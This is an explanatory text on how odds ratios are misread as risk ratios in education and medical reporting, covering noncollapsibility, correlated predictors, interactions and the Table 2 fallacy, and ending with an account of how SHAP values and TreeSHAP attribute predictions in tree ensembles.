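The Department for Education also reported an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. It fitted a logistic regression to data on 478,495 pupils in England who took their GCSEs, the national exams at age 16, in 2023. The model estimated the odds of achieving at least grade 5 in both English and mathematics, controlling for earlier results, poverty, special needs and the school attended. Pupils who attended 95–100% of the time had 1.9 times the odds of pupils who attended 90–95%. The department reported that the first group was "1.9 times more likely" to succeed, and that missing just 10 days cut the likelihood by around 50%.

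Figures in a footnote to the report contradict the claim that missing 10 days halved the chance of success. In the top attendance band, 56% of pupils reached the grade. The odds in the next band were 0.80, which corresponds to 44%. Before any adjustment, pupils with the best attendance were therefore 1.26 times as likely to succeed, although the footnote describes them as 1.6 times more likely. If missing 10 days had halved the chance of success, only 28% of pupils in the next band would have reached the grade.

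Applying the adjusted odds ratio of 1.9 to a baseline of 56% gives 40%, a gap of 16 percentage points. That is wider than the unadjusted gap of 12 points, even though poor pupils, who do worse in these exams, are less common in the top band. The gap is probably wider because the shortcut described above applies an adjusted odds ratio to the average risk of a large mixed group. The department could have settled this by calculating an average marginal effect, but its report does not include one.

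The exaggeration is greater when the attendance bands being compared are further apart. A chart in the report presents pupils in the top attendance band as 23.3 times more likely to succeed than those who attended less than half the time. The unadjusted figures imply success rates of 56% and about 4%, a ratio of roughly 13.

The department also explained odds ratios wrongly. To show why readers should not rank predictors by odds ratio, it described one factor that raises the chance of success from 40% to 80% and another that raises it from 5% to 10%, and gave both an odds ratio of 2. The odds ratios are actually 6 and 2.1; the risk ratio is 2 in both cases.

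The same error then appeared in other documents. In March 2025 the Department for Education told parents, in *Why school attendance matters, and what we're doing to improve it* (2025), that pupils with near-perfect attendance were "almost twice as likely" to get the grades. It repeated "1.9 times more likely" in *The impact of school absence on lifetime earnings*, a report meant to supply figures for cost-benefit analysis. By August the department had changed the parents' post to "almost double the odds". Its March 2026 guidance, *Attendance* (2026), also describes children who miss two to four weeks of Year 11, the exam year, as having "half the odds" of a grade 5 in English and mathematics.

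The new wording is accurate, but without a percentage beside it many parents will probably still read it as "half the chance". The department already had the figures to say more clearly that 56 of every 100 pupils who attended at least 95% of the time got the grades, compared with 44 of every 100 who attended 90–95% of the time. It would need to add that the two groups differ in other ways.

FFT Education Datalab's *Exploring the relationship between Year 11 absence and GCSE results* (2025) criticizes the department's use of odds ratios as "at best, unintuitive and, at worst, misleading". The group, which analyzes school data in England, reported differences in grades instead, and these are much easier for head teachers to understand. Among pupils who had missed less than 2% of the previous year, those who missed 5–10% of Year 11 scored about half a grade lower per subject than those who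 again missed less than 2%.

### How often people misread odds ratios

A 1999 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* examined doctors' referrals for cardiac catheterization, a heart test. It found an odds ratio of 0.60 for women compared with men, and the same for black patients compared with white patients. A trade report, *Race and sex influence catheterization referral* (1999), misread this as a risk ratio and told readers that women received 60% of the referrals given to men, and black patients 60% of those given to white patients. If doctors refer 90% of one group, an odds ratio of 0.60 means that they refer 84% of the other.

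The study made headlines in *USA Today*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *New York Times*, according to Dartmouth Medicine's *Race in cardiac care*. That July, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch of Dartmouth published a critique in the same journal, whose title began "Misunderstandings About the Effects of Race and Sex". A six-point gap in referrals could still be a serious injustice, but it is much smaller than a 40% shortfall.

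Researchers also misread odds ratios as risk ratios. In *The odds are it's wrong*, Voas and Watt (2024) cite a review of two leading obstetrics journals, which found that 26% of articles using odds ratios (39 of 151) read them as risk ratios without justification. They also found the error in statistics textbooks, including one that kept a faulty example into its second edition. In their own example, 60% of men pass a course and the odds ratio for women is 2. This means that 75% of women pass, so women are 1.25 times as likely to pass as men.

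Of 130 published education studies that used logistic regression, only 10.7% reported marginal effects or predicted probabilities. The odds ratio was the most common measure of effect, and authors tended to interpret it as a risk ratio.

Reading an odds ratio as a risk ratio (the ratio of two probabilities) exaggerates an effect more when the outcome is common. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* (Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2011) examined 193 medical trials with a yes-or-no main outcome. Only 24 reported an odds ratio for it, and in five of those the odds ratio differed from the risk ratio by more than 100%. School outcomes such as passing an exam are often common, so the gap between the two ratios may be large more often in education than in these trials.

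Most of this evidence concerns what authors and journalists wrote, not what officials understood or did. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* (Gallis and Turner, 2019) states that policymakers and the public frequently make the same mistake, which is plausible given how often experts make it. Some direct evidence comes from 103 medical and law students, few of whom could correctly convert a relative frequency into odds. If trained readers struggle with odds, a footnote explaining the odds ratio is unlikely to help a school board much.

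### When to report the odds ratio

Some journals now discourage odds ratios. *Health Services Research* asks authors to report marginal effects instead, except in case-control studies. Norton and three co-authors welcomed the policy in "Requiem for odds ratios".

The exception exists because a case-control study cannot estimate risks on its own. Researchers choose a group of people with the outcome (cases), such as dropouts, and a group without it (controls), then compare their histories. Suppose a district has 10,000 students, of whom 500 dropped out, and its analysts want to know whether changing schools is a risk factor. Interviewing everyone would cost too much, so they interview all 500 dropouts and a random 500 of the other 9,500 students.

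| | Dropped out | Stayed, whole district | Stayed, interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed schools | 200 | 1,900 | 100 |
| Did not change schools | 300 | 7,600 | 400 |

Among the students interviewed, 67% of those who changed schools dropped out, compared with 43% of those who did not. These percentages are useless as estimates of risk, because they depend on how many students who had not dropped out the analysts chose to interview. In the whole district, the risks are 9.5% and 3.8%. The odds ratio is 2.67 in both sets of figures, because interviewing one in 19 of the students who did not drop out divides their number by 19 in both groups, and this factor cancels in the ratio. If the district knows from its records that 3.8% of students who never changed schools drop out, the conversion formula recovers the 9.5% risk for those who did.

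In a case-control study, how researchers choose the controls affects what the odds ratio estimates. *Understanding and reporting odds ratios as rate-ratio estimates in case-control studies* (Kerr, Greenland and colleagues, 2023) covers designs where it estimates a ratio of rates (events per unit of time).

For rare outcomes, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio, so the choice between them hardly matters. If 1% of students face expulsion, an odds ratio of 2 means a risk of 1.98%, so "about twice as likely" is a fair description. Norton and colleagues warn that the gap between the two ratios grows as the baseline risk passes 10%.

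The odds ratio also belongs in the technical table of any logistic regression, next to the average marginal effect, so that others can apply the result to their own students. A university where 15% of students without scholarships drop out could not apply the 22-point reduction from Portalegre, because it is larger than that rate. It could instead put the odds ratio of 0.396 into the formula and get a dropout risk of 6.5% for scholarship holders, assuming scholarships have the same odds ratio there.

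## How odds ratios mislead when predictors are omitted, correlated or interact

The odds ratio for scholarships at Portalegre might not hold at another university, even if scholarships helped similar students equally at both. The size of an odds ratio also depends on how much students differ in ways the model leaves out.

### Omitted predictors and noncollapsibility

Suppose a school tutors a random half of its students for an exam. Half of the students are well prepared and half are not.

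| Students | Pass rate without tutoring | Pass rate with tutoring | Gain | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well prepared | 50% | 90% | 40 points | 9 |
| Less prepared | 10% | 50% | 40 points | 9 |
| Everyone | 30% | 70% | 40 points | 5.4 |

The school chose the tutored students at random, so preparation can't confound this comparison. The odds ratio still falls from 9 to 5.4 when the analyst leaves preparation out of the model. This is called noncollapsibility, meaning that an odds ratio changes when the analyst adds or removes another cause of the outcome, even without confounding.

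The two figures differ because one comes from averaging log-odds and the other from averaging probabilities. A logistic regression that includes preparation works in log-odds. Without tutoring, the log-odds of passing are 0 for well-prepared students and −2.20 for the others, so the mean is −1.10, which corresponds to a pass rate of 25%. With tutoring, the mean is 1.10, or 75%, and going from 25% to 75% multiplies the odds by 9. The school's actual pass rates, 30% and 70%, are averages of probabilities. They are closer to 50%, so the odds ratio between them is smaller.

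Neither odds ratio is wrong. The 9 applies to students with the same preparation, and statisticians call it a conditional odds ratio. The 5.4 applies to the student body as a whole, and they call it a marginal odds ratio. Karlson and Jann (2023), in *Marginal Odds Ratios*, give an approximate link between the two:

$$\log(OR_{\text{marginal}}) \approx \frac{\log(OR_{\text{conditional}})}{\sqrt{1 + 0.35\,\beta^2 v}}$$

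Here β is the coefficient of the omitted predictor and *v* is its variance. The marginal odds ratio is always the closer of the two to 1, and the gap grows with the strength and spread of the omitted predictor. (The formula assumes that this predictor follows a bell curve. Preparation has only two values here, so the formula gives 6.3 instead of 5.4.)

Leaving a predictor out of a logistic regression can move another predictor's odds ratio closer to 1, even when the two are unrelated. In the simulations in Mood's *Logistic Regression* (2010), the true odds ratio for one predictor was 2.72. When Mood left out a second, unrelated predictor, the estimate fell to about 2.6 if the omitted predictor had a coefficient of 0.5, and to about 1.8 if it had a coefficient of 2. *Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) gives a deliberately extreme example, in which a treatment has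 an odds ratio of 10 for every kind of patient but only 1.6 overall. *Rothman diagrams* (2025) shows that the change is small unless the omitted predictor is a strong cause of the outcome and the odds ratio is far from 1. Earlier grades strongly predict most school outcomes, so a model that leaves them out is likely to have this problem.

The simplest remedy is the average marginal effect, which is 40 percentage points in the tutoring example with or without preparation in the model. In another of Mood's simulations, adding an unrelated predictor raised an odds ratio from 1.87 to 2.73, while the average marginal effect barely changed, from 14.3 points to 14.2. An analyst who needs a ratio can report the marginal odds ratio, calculated from the two averaged predictions (70% and 30% in the tutoring example).

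### Comparing odds ratios across models, schools, countries and years

Researchers often add predictors to a model and treat the change in an odds ratio as a measure of confounding. In UCLA's honors-class example, the odds ratio for female students rises from 1.81 to 2.66. Part of that rise could come from score differences between female and male students and part from noncollapsibility, but the two odds ratios alone aren't enough to tell how much comes from each.

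*Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression* (Schuster, Twisk and colleagues, 2021) describes how to separate confounding bias from noncollapsibility using inverse probability weighting. Suppose the tutoring school now tutors 150 of its 200 less-prepared students but only 50 of its 200 well-prepared ones. With the same pass rates as before, 120 of the 200 tutored students pass and 80 of the 200 others do, which gives an odds ratio of 2.25.

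The analyst then weights each student by one divided by the probability that a student with the same preparation would be in that student's group, tutored or untutored. Less-prepared students had a 75% chance of tutoring, so each one who was tutored counts as 1.33 students. Well-prepared students had a 25% chance, so each one who was tutored counts as 4. In the weighted data, the tutored and untutored groups are equally well prepared, their pass rates are again 70% and 30%, and the odds ratio is 5.4. Confounding therefore accounts for the change from 2.25 to 5.4, and noncollapsibility accounts for the change from 5.4 to 9, the odds ratio from a regression that includes preparation. Attributing the whole change to confounding would overstate the confounding. The two can also change the odds ratio in opposite directions, in which case the total change may understate the confounding or hide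 it completely.

Mood explains that adding a predictor unrelated to the others can only move an odds ratio away from 1. When Sidebotham and Jones adjusted for age, the odds ratio for kidney disease fell toward 1. Noncollapsibility can't explain that fall, so age was a confounder.

Comparing countries is harder, because the same predictors may explain more in one country than in another. Karlson and Jann compared the children of parents with and without college degrees in the United States and Denmark. They asked how much more likely the children of graduates were to finish college, after adjusting for ability test scores.

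| Measure of the adjusted gap | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional odds ratio, from the logistic regression | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Marginal odds ratio | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Average marginal effect | 17 points | 20 points |

The gap is larger in the United States by the first measure, equal by the second and larger in Denmark by the third. None of the differences between the countries is statistically significant, so it is safest to treat the adjusted gaps as similar. The conditional odds ratio is higher in the United States partly because test scores predict college completion more strongly there.

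An odds ratio can also change over time while the effect on each individual stays the same. *On estimands in sequential target trial emulation* (2026) reports simulations in which a treatment always had the same effect on a person's log-odds, but the estimated odds ratios rose from one period to the next. The yearly models left out another cause of the outcome, and the odds ratios rose because people became more alike in that cause. A university that refits a dropout model every year could see the same change if its students became more alike in a cause of dropout that the model omits.

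Pooling the results of several schools doesn't avoid the problem. If the two groups in the tutoring example were two schools, each would have an odds ratio of 9, and combining the two estimates would also give 9, but the odds ratio for the district as a whole would still be 5.4. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) examines this mismatch in meta-analyses, which pool the estimates of separate studies.

Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, think researchers have become too alarmed by Mood's warning. They argue that every average effect depends on the group studied, so a difference between two groups' effects is a fact about the groups, not an error. This seems right for questions about the groups themselves. But a ministry comparing the odds ratios for tutoring in two districts probably wants to know whether the same student would gain more in one than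 in the other, and the odds ratios don't show that if the districts' students differ in ways the model omits.

Comparing predicted pass rates, with and without tutoring, for the same kinds of students in each district is safer. An average marginal effect for each district is also useful if the analyst averages over the relevant students. Meyer and Wu (2026) warn in *Misleading Estimates from Nonlinear Models with a Binary Outcome* that an average over a full sample can mislead when the question concerns only part of it. For a program that serves poor students, for example, the average should cover only those students.

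### A qualification for case-control studies

Case-control studies always report odds ratios, so it might seem that they always suffer from noncollapsibility. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, shows that it depends on how the researchers chose the controls. For a study of dropout there are three usual ways:

- Researchers can choose controls from the students who have still not dropped out at the end of the study. The result estimates the ordinary odds ratio, which is noncollapsible.
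- They can choose controls from all students enrolled at the start, including some who later drop out. The result estimates the risk ratio, which is collapsible.
- They can choose controls from the students still enrolled as each dropout leaves. The result estimates a ratio of rates, which is noncollapsible but usually less so.

In Pearce's example, 22.5% of 40,000 people get a disease. Exposure doubles the risk in both sexes and is equally common in both, so sex is not a confounder. Adjusting for sex changes the odds ratio only from 2.43 to 2.50, and the rate ratio from 2.18 to 2.20. When the outcome is rare in the population, adjusting for a variable like sex barely changes the results in all three kinds of study, even if half of the people in the study are cases.

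The district in the previous section chose its controls from students who had stayed, but noncollapsibility would hardly affect its odds ratio because only 5% of its students dropped out. Pearce considers noncollapsibility trivial in most epidemiology. It is more likely to matter in education, where outcomes such as passing an exam or finishing college are often common and strongly predicted by earlier attainment.

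### Correlated predictors

Adding every available predictor to avoid omission introduces collinearity, because many predictors in school records nearly duplicate each other. Romero and colleagues dealt with this in the Portalegre data by dropping the first of the two semesters.

The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures what keeping both would have cost. To calculate it for one predictor, the analyst fits a linear regression that predicts it from all the others and notes *R*², the share of its variation that they explain:

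$$VIF = \frac{1}{1 - R^2}$$

Correlation with other predictors multiplies a predictor's standard error by roughly the square root of its VIF. With only the two semesters' counts of passed courses in the model, *R*² is the square of their correlation of 0.92, or 0.85. The VIF is then 6.5, which makes the standard errors about 2.6 times larger.

Suppose that passing more courses lowers the risk of dropout equally in both semesters, with a true odds ratio of 0.67 per standard deviation. If the standard error would be 0.12 without the correlation between the two semesters' course counts, an estimate of 0.67 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.85. With the correlation, the interval would run from 0.37 to 1.22.

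The two estimates also tend to err in opposite directions, so when one odds ratio is too low, the other is too high. In about one sample in five, one of the two would be above 1, and an official would then conclude that passing more courses in the first semester makes students more likely to drop out.

For students who pass one standard deviation more courses in both semesters, the same data give a precise odds ratio of 0.45, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.57. The best remedy here is therefore to replace the two predictors with the total number of courses passed in the year. Dropping one of them also works if the table then describes the other as a measure of the whole year's progress.

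A change of sign isn't always due to chance. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* revisits an example in which treated and untreated patients died at the same rate, and treatment was associated with death only once the analysis adjusted for sex. An analyst who sees a sign change should check the confidence interval first. If it is wide and includes 1, the new sign means little. If it is narrow, the added predictor may have removed confounding.

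Even a precise odds ratio can describe a combination of predictor values that no student has. In a model that includes both age and school grade, the odds ratio for age compares students in the same grade who differ by a year. Most of the older ones have repeated a grade or started school late, so the odds ratio is a poor measure of the effect of growing older. Westreich and Greenland (2013) note in *The Table 2 Fallacy* that holding some predictors fixed while changing others can describe a combination that nobody would consider in reality. An analyst can check for this by counting the students with each combination of the two predictors, and leave out comparisons that involve almost no students.

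Analysts often treat a VIF above 5 or 10 as a warning, so the two semesters would exceed the lower cutoff but not the higher one. Both cutoffs are crude because the VIF ignores sample size. A model of a million students can estimate a predictor with a VIF of 10 precisely, while a model of 100 students may be too imprecise to use even with a VIF of 1. The confidence interval already includes the effect of the correlation, and the VIF only helps explain why the interval is wide.

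The VIF also misses some problems. It looks for straight-line relationships, but a school might put both its weakest and its strongest students in small classes. Class size and test scores could then be uncorrelated, with a VIF of 1, although no average student is in a small class. In logistic regression, students with a predicted risk near 50% also carry more information than those near 0% or 100%, and the ordinary VIF counts them all equally. Two predictors could be closely correlated among the students who matter most to the estimate and only weakly correlated overall. Weighting each student by *p*(1 − *p*) in the regression that produces *R*² deals with this. No version of the VIF can detect a confounder that the records leave out. (Correlated predictors cause different problems for SHAP values.)

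### Interactions and product terms

In the invented school from the first section, only students who are both poor and often absent have a higher risk of dropping out. A logistic regression with absence and poverty as its only predictors estimates a single odds ratio for absence, the same for poor students and others. The estimate is about 4.2, but the actual odds ratio is 9 among poor students and 1 among the rest.

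| Students (100 in each group) | Actual risk | Risk predicted without a product term |
|---|---|---|
| Neither absent nor poor | 10% | 4% |
| Absent only | 10% | 16% |
| Poor only | 10% | 16% |
| Absent and poor | 50% | 44% |

The model predicts the average risk correctly but gets the risk wrong for every group. A counselor who relied on it would worry too much about poor students with good attendance and too little about students who are neither poor nor often absent.

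To fix this, the analyst adds a product term, a new column that multiplies the two predictors. Absence (*A*) and poverty (*P*) are coded 1 for yes and 0 for no, so the product is 1 only for students who are both:

$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 P + \beta_3 (A \times P)$$

The model should also keep the two original predictors. For the invented school, the estimates are β₀ = −2.20, β₁ = 0, β₂ = 0 and β₃ = 2.20. The model now reproduces all four risks exactly.

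The odds ratio for absence is *e* to the power β₁, or 1, among students who are not poor, and *e* to the power β₁ + β₃, or 9, among poor students. The exponentiated product term is also 9, but it is the ratio of those two odds ratios (9 divided by 1), not the effect of anything on its own. Software prints 1 for absence, 1 for poverty and 9 for the product, so a reader who doesn't know the convention could conclude that neither absence nor poverty matters. Showing officials the risk in each of the four groups is much clearer.

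When a model includes the product of two predictors, each predictor's own coefficient applies only where the other predictor is zero. This is not a problem for poverty, where zero means "not poor". But if a model multiplies absence by age, the coefficient for absence applies to students aged zero. Westreich and Greenland recommend first subtracting a typical value, such as 18 years, from age so that the coefficient applies to students of that age. They also advise choosing units large enough to matter, because a product term measured per day of absence can look negligible even when the difference over a month is large.

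Product terms need a lot of data. With 400 students, the 95% confidence interval for the 9 in the invented school runs from 2.7 to 30, and few real interactions are that strong. An analyst who tests many possible products will also find some by chance, so it's better to choose a few in advance, on the basis of what teachers or earlier studies suggest. (SHAP values can hide an interaction in another way.)

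### Interaction on two scales

Two predictors can interact on the odds scale but not on the probability scale, or the reverse. In two more invented districts, frequent absence goes with a higher risk of dropout among both poor and better-off students.

| District and students | Risk with regular attendance | Risk with frequent absence | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, better off | 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 points | 2 |
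| North, poor | 30% | 46% | 16 points | 2 |
| South, better off | 5% | 15% | 10 points | 3.4 |
| South, poor | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.6 |

In North, the product term is zero, yet the rise in risk associated with absence is more than three times as large among poor students. In South, the rise is the same for both groups, yet the product term is negative, which could be read as absence mattering less for poor students. Bloome and Ang (2022), in *Is the Effect Larger in Group A or B?*, use the term "flipped signs" for cases where the group with the larger effect differs between the probability and log-odds scales, and provide inequalities for checking whether this happens in a given study.

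Odds ratios and percentage points can also show different trends. Karlson and Jann studied Americans' support for a right of white residents to keep black people out of their neighborhoods. Between 1976 and 1996, the gap between people with and without college degrees shrank from 21 percentage points to 9, while the marginal odds ratio only moved from 0.37 to 0.40. Support fell in both groups, which left less room for a gap in percentage points. Similarly, if dropout is falling overall, a ministry that tracks the gap between rich and poor students could report progress or none, depending on which measure it uses.

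Sociologists disagree about which scale to use. The post *Testing for interaction via average change in probabilities* reports that the editors of the *American Sociological Review* told contributors in 2018 not to judge an interaction by the coefficient of the product term. The post rejects this as a blanket rule, and rightly, since the coefficient is a sound test of whether odds ratios differ. But officials mostly need to know how many students would be affected, and the probability scale is the right one for that. Long and Mustillo (2018), in *Using predictions and marginal effects to compare groups in regression models*, develop tests that compare groups on that scale. For the two districts, this would mean reporting the differences of 4.5, 16 and 10 points with confidence intervals.

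### The Table 2 fallacy

Medical papers often list the adjusted odds ratios for all predictors in a single table. Westreich and Greenland warn that this encourages readers to interpret every odds ratio in the same way. Even when the model fits perfectly, the odds ratios from one regression can measure different kinds of effect.

In another invented school, poverty makes students miss class, and missing class makes them drop out. 60% of poor students and 20% of the others are often absent. Students who are often absent have a 40% risk of dropping out, and the rest have a 10% risk, whether or not they are poor. A logistic regression with both predictors gives an odds ratio of 6 for absence and 1 for poverty.

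In this school, 28% of poor students drop out, compared with 16% of the others, an odds ratio of 2. An official could still conclude from the row for poverty that poverty has no effect. That row compares poor and better-off students with the same attendance, so it gives only what epidemiologists call the direct effect of poverty. It leaves out the effect through absence, which is the whole effect in this school. The row for absence gives the total effect of absence, because poverty comes before absence.

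Odds ratios in the same table can also differ in how much confounding they contain. Suppose parents with little schooling earn less and their children are more likely to drop out, but parents' schooling affects attendance only through income. In a model of absence and poverty that omits parents' schooling, adjusting for poverty removes this confounding from the odds ratio for absence. The odds ratio for poverty still includes some of the effect of parents' schooling.

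The remedy is to fit a separate model for each question. Before fitting each one, the analyst draws a diagram of what probably causes what. A model that estimates the total effect of one predictor should include the common causes of that predictor and the outcome, and leave out anything the predictor affects. In the example, the model for the effect of absence includes poverty, while the model for the effect of poverty leaves out absence. DAGitty's *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a teaching page for software that draws such diagrams, says that a direct effect can have the opposite sign to the total effect.

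Researchers differ on what to do with the remaining rows. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, says they are not worth reporting. Westreich and Greenland would move the other predictors to a footnote, or keep their odds ratios and label them as direct effects where accurate. Leaving the rows out seems better for a report to officials, since few of them will read the label.

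In their Portalegre study, Romero and colleagues list scholarships and tuition debt in the same table, and they match students on debt when they estimate the effect of scholarships. If a scholarship helps students pay their tuition, and paying it helps them stay, holding debt fixed leaves out part of the benefit the university is paying for. A model of the scholarship's total effect would adjust for students' debt only as it stood before the award.

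## Computing SHAP values for a tree ensemble

A random forest or XGBoost model has no coefficients to exponentiate, so analysts need another way to work out how much each predictor contributed to a prediction. SHAP values do this with a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

### Shapley's rule

Shapley published the rule in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*. A game in this sense is a list of payoffs, one for every group of players that could form. Later, Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described a player's value as the amount the player can expect to add to a group that forms at random. In other words, the players arrive one at a time in random order, each gets credit for the change in payoff on arrival, and the Shapley value is a player's average credit over all the possible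 orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* players, *S* is a group without player *i*, |*S*| is its size, and *v* is the payoff. The fraction is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before player *i*. With three players there are six orders. A given player comes first in two, second in two (once after each of the others), and last in two.

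Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, lists the three axioms from which Shapley derived the formula:

- **Efficiency.** The players' values add up to the payoff of the whole group, and a player who never changes any group's payoff gets nothing.
- **Symmetry.** Renaming the players changes nothing, so two players who always add the same amount get the same value.
- **Linearity.** If the same players play two games and add the payoffs together, each player's value is the sum of that player's values in the two games.

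No other formula satisfies all three.

### From games to predictions

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats a prediction as a game in which the predictors are the players. The payoff of a group of predictors is the average prediction when only their values are known. This is the base value when no values are known, and the model's prediction for the student when all of them are.

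For a student at the invented school who is poor and often absent, there are four payoffs:

| Known about the student | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Often absent | 30% |
| Poor | 30% |
| Often absent and poor | 50% |

If absence comes first, it adds 10 points and poverty then adds 20. If poverty comes first, it adds 10 points and absence then adds 20. Each feature adds 15 points on average, and adding both averages to the 20% baseline gives the prediction of 50%.

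An older shortcut follows the student down the tree and credits the feature used at each split with the change in the average prediction. If absence is at the top of the tree, absence gets 10 points and poverty gets 20. If poverty is at the top, absence gets 20 and poverty gets 10, although the two trees make identical predictions. The SHAP library for Python still offers the shortcut as a fast approximation, but according to its documentation, the shortcut puts too much weight on lower splits.

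Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley's formula is the only way to credit each predictor with a single number that has three properties:

- **Local accuracy.** The values and the base value add up to the prediction.
- **Missingness.** A predictor whose value is missing gets no credit.
- **Consistency.** If a model changes so that a predictor adds at least as much as before, whatever else is known, its value does not fall.

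Other importance measures for trees often lack consistency. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) compares two small trees that predict disease from fever and cough. Gain, a common measure, adds up the improvement from each predictor's splits. In the second tree, gain ranks cough below fever even though cough matters more.

They also showed 34 people the first tree, which has the same structure as the invented school example. In this tree, a patient with both symptoms has a risk score of 80, against an average of 20. When people were asked to divide the 60 extra points between fever and cough, more chose an equal split than any other. This suggests that the rule fits intuition in a very simple case, but it doesn't show that people understand SHAP values for a model with 30 predictors.

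The proof that the values are unique assumes that the payoffs, here the predictions with some values unknown, are already defined. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list three common ways to define them. An analyst can fill in the unknown values from a single reference case, from background data regardless of what is known (interventional SHAP), or from cases that resemble the student in what is known (conditional SHAP). The last two always agree only when the predictors are independent, so two analysts can both follow Shapley's formula and get different answers.

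### How TreeSHAP gets exact values quickly

With 30 predictors, there are about a billion groups whose payoffs would need calculating. For most kinds of model, software therefore estimates SHAP values from a sample of groups. Lundberg, Erion and Lee found a way to get exact values for trees, called TreeSHAP, and it works roughly as follows:

1. Take one tree at a time. Because of linearity, a student's SHAP values for a boosted model are the sums of the values for its trees. For a random forest, they are the averages.
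2. Within a tree, take one leaf at a time. Only the predictors on the path to that leaf can get credit from it.
3. For each split on the path, find the share of the student that continues toward the leaf. If the predictor's value is known, the share is 1 or 0. If not, it is the share of training students at that split who went that way.
4. Multiply the leaf's value by these shares to get the payoff for each group of known predictors, and apply Shapley's formula.
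5. Add the results over all leaves and trees.

For the poor, often absent student, the tree with absence at the top has three leaves:

| Leaf | Leaf's value | Credit to absence | Credit to poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not often absent | 10 | −5 | 0 |
| Often absent, not poor | 10 | +1.25 | −3.75 |
| Often absent and poor | 50 | +18.75 | +18.75 |
| Total | | +15 | +15 |

Both splits divide the training students who reach them equally between the two branches. The last leaf's payoff is therefore 12.5 with neither predictor known, 25 with either one known and 50 with both known. Each predictor adds 12.5 if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, for an average of 18.75.

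TreeSHAP is fast because it does not list the groups in step 4. A group's weight in Shapley's formula depends only on its size, so TreeSHAP can keep one running total for each group size and update these totals at each split as it moves down a tree.

The number of steps TreeSHAP takes grows with the number of leaves times the square of the tree's depth. For the largest Portalegre model, with up to 12,800 leaves and six levels of splits, that is about 460,000 steps per student. Going through every subset of the 30 predictors would take about 14 trillion steps. In a test by Lundberg and colleagues, TreeSHAP explained a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees and 100 predictors in 0.08 seconds.

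### Two modes and their background data

The steps above describe TreeSHAP's path-dependent mode. It needs no separate background data, because the fitted model stores how many training students went down each branch.

The interventional mode uses a background dataset that the analyst supplies. Chen, Lundberg and Lee, in *Understanding Shapley value explanation algorithms for trees*, explain it as comparing the student with one background student at a time. For each comparison, the software builds hybrid students, who have some values from the student being explained and the rest from the background student, and applies Shapley's formula to the predictions for them. It then averages the results over the background data.

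In the invented school there are four kinds of background student, in equal numbers:

| Background student | Prediction | Credit to absence | Credit to poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often absent and poor | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Often absent only | 10% | 0 | +40 |
| Poor only | 10% | +40 | 0 |
| Neither | 10% | +20 | +20 |
| Average | 20% | +15 | +15 |

The two modes agree here because absence and poverty are uncorrelated. Suppose instead that 60% of poor students and 20% of the others are often absent, and that the model's predictions stay the same. The base value is then 22%, and the student's remaining 28 points divide in different ways:

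| Mode | Absence | Poverty |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | +16 | +12 |
| Path-dependent, tree with absence at the top | +21 | +7 |
| Path-dependent, tree with poverty at the top | +12 | +16 |

In the first tree, only absent students reach the split on poverty, and 75% of them are poor. Once absence is known, the path-dependent mode therefore uses a 75% chance of poverty, while the interventional mode uses the school's overall 50%. The path-dependent values depend on the order of the splits, which is arbitrary here. An ensemble contains trees with many different orders, so some of this dependence may average out, but that isn't guaranteed.

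The path-dependent mode is not a reliable way to get conditional SHAP values either. Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021), in *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, tested it on simulated data for which they could calculate the true conditional averages. Its estimates were often far from the truth. The interventional mode seems the better default for a report, because its background data are explicit and it gives the same values for any two models with the same predictions. (Whether to respect correlation when filling in unknown values is a separate choice.)

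It isn't always obvious which mode the software is using. Since version 0.47, the SHAP library has used the interventional mode if the analyst supplies background data and the path-dependent mode otherwise. Another Python library, shapiq, uses the path-dependent mode by default. "Interventional" refers to changing the model's inputs, not to changing anything in a student's life.

### Choosing the background data

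The SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen background cases, and the running time grows in proportion to their number. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) used 200 in *Explainable AI for Trees*.

Who is in the background data matters more than the exact number. The same poor, often absent student gets a different explanation from each of these groups:

| Background data | Base value | Absence | Poverty |
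|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 20% | +15 | +15 |
| Poor students | 30% | +20 | 0 |
| Students who attend regularly | 10% | +30 | +10 |

All three rows are correct answers to different questions. The second explains why the student's risk is higher than that of other poor students, so it attributes none of the difference to poverty. A counselor at a school where nearly everyone is poor might find that row the most useful, while a ministry comparing students nationally would want the first.

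Sarpong and Commey argue that studies should always report the reference group and how they filled in unknown values. In a report to a school board, a chart's caption could read "compared with 500 randomly chosen students in the district".

### Log-odds or probability

SHAP values are in the units of the model's output, which is a probability for a random forest in scikit-learn and log-odds for XGBoost with its usual settings for a yes-or-no outcome. The SHAP documentation calls XGBoost's output a "log odds ratio", but this is a mistake, because an odds ratio compares two odds and the output describes only one student's odds.

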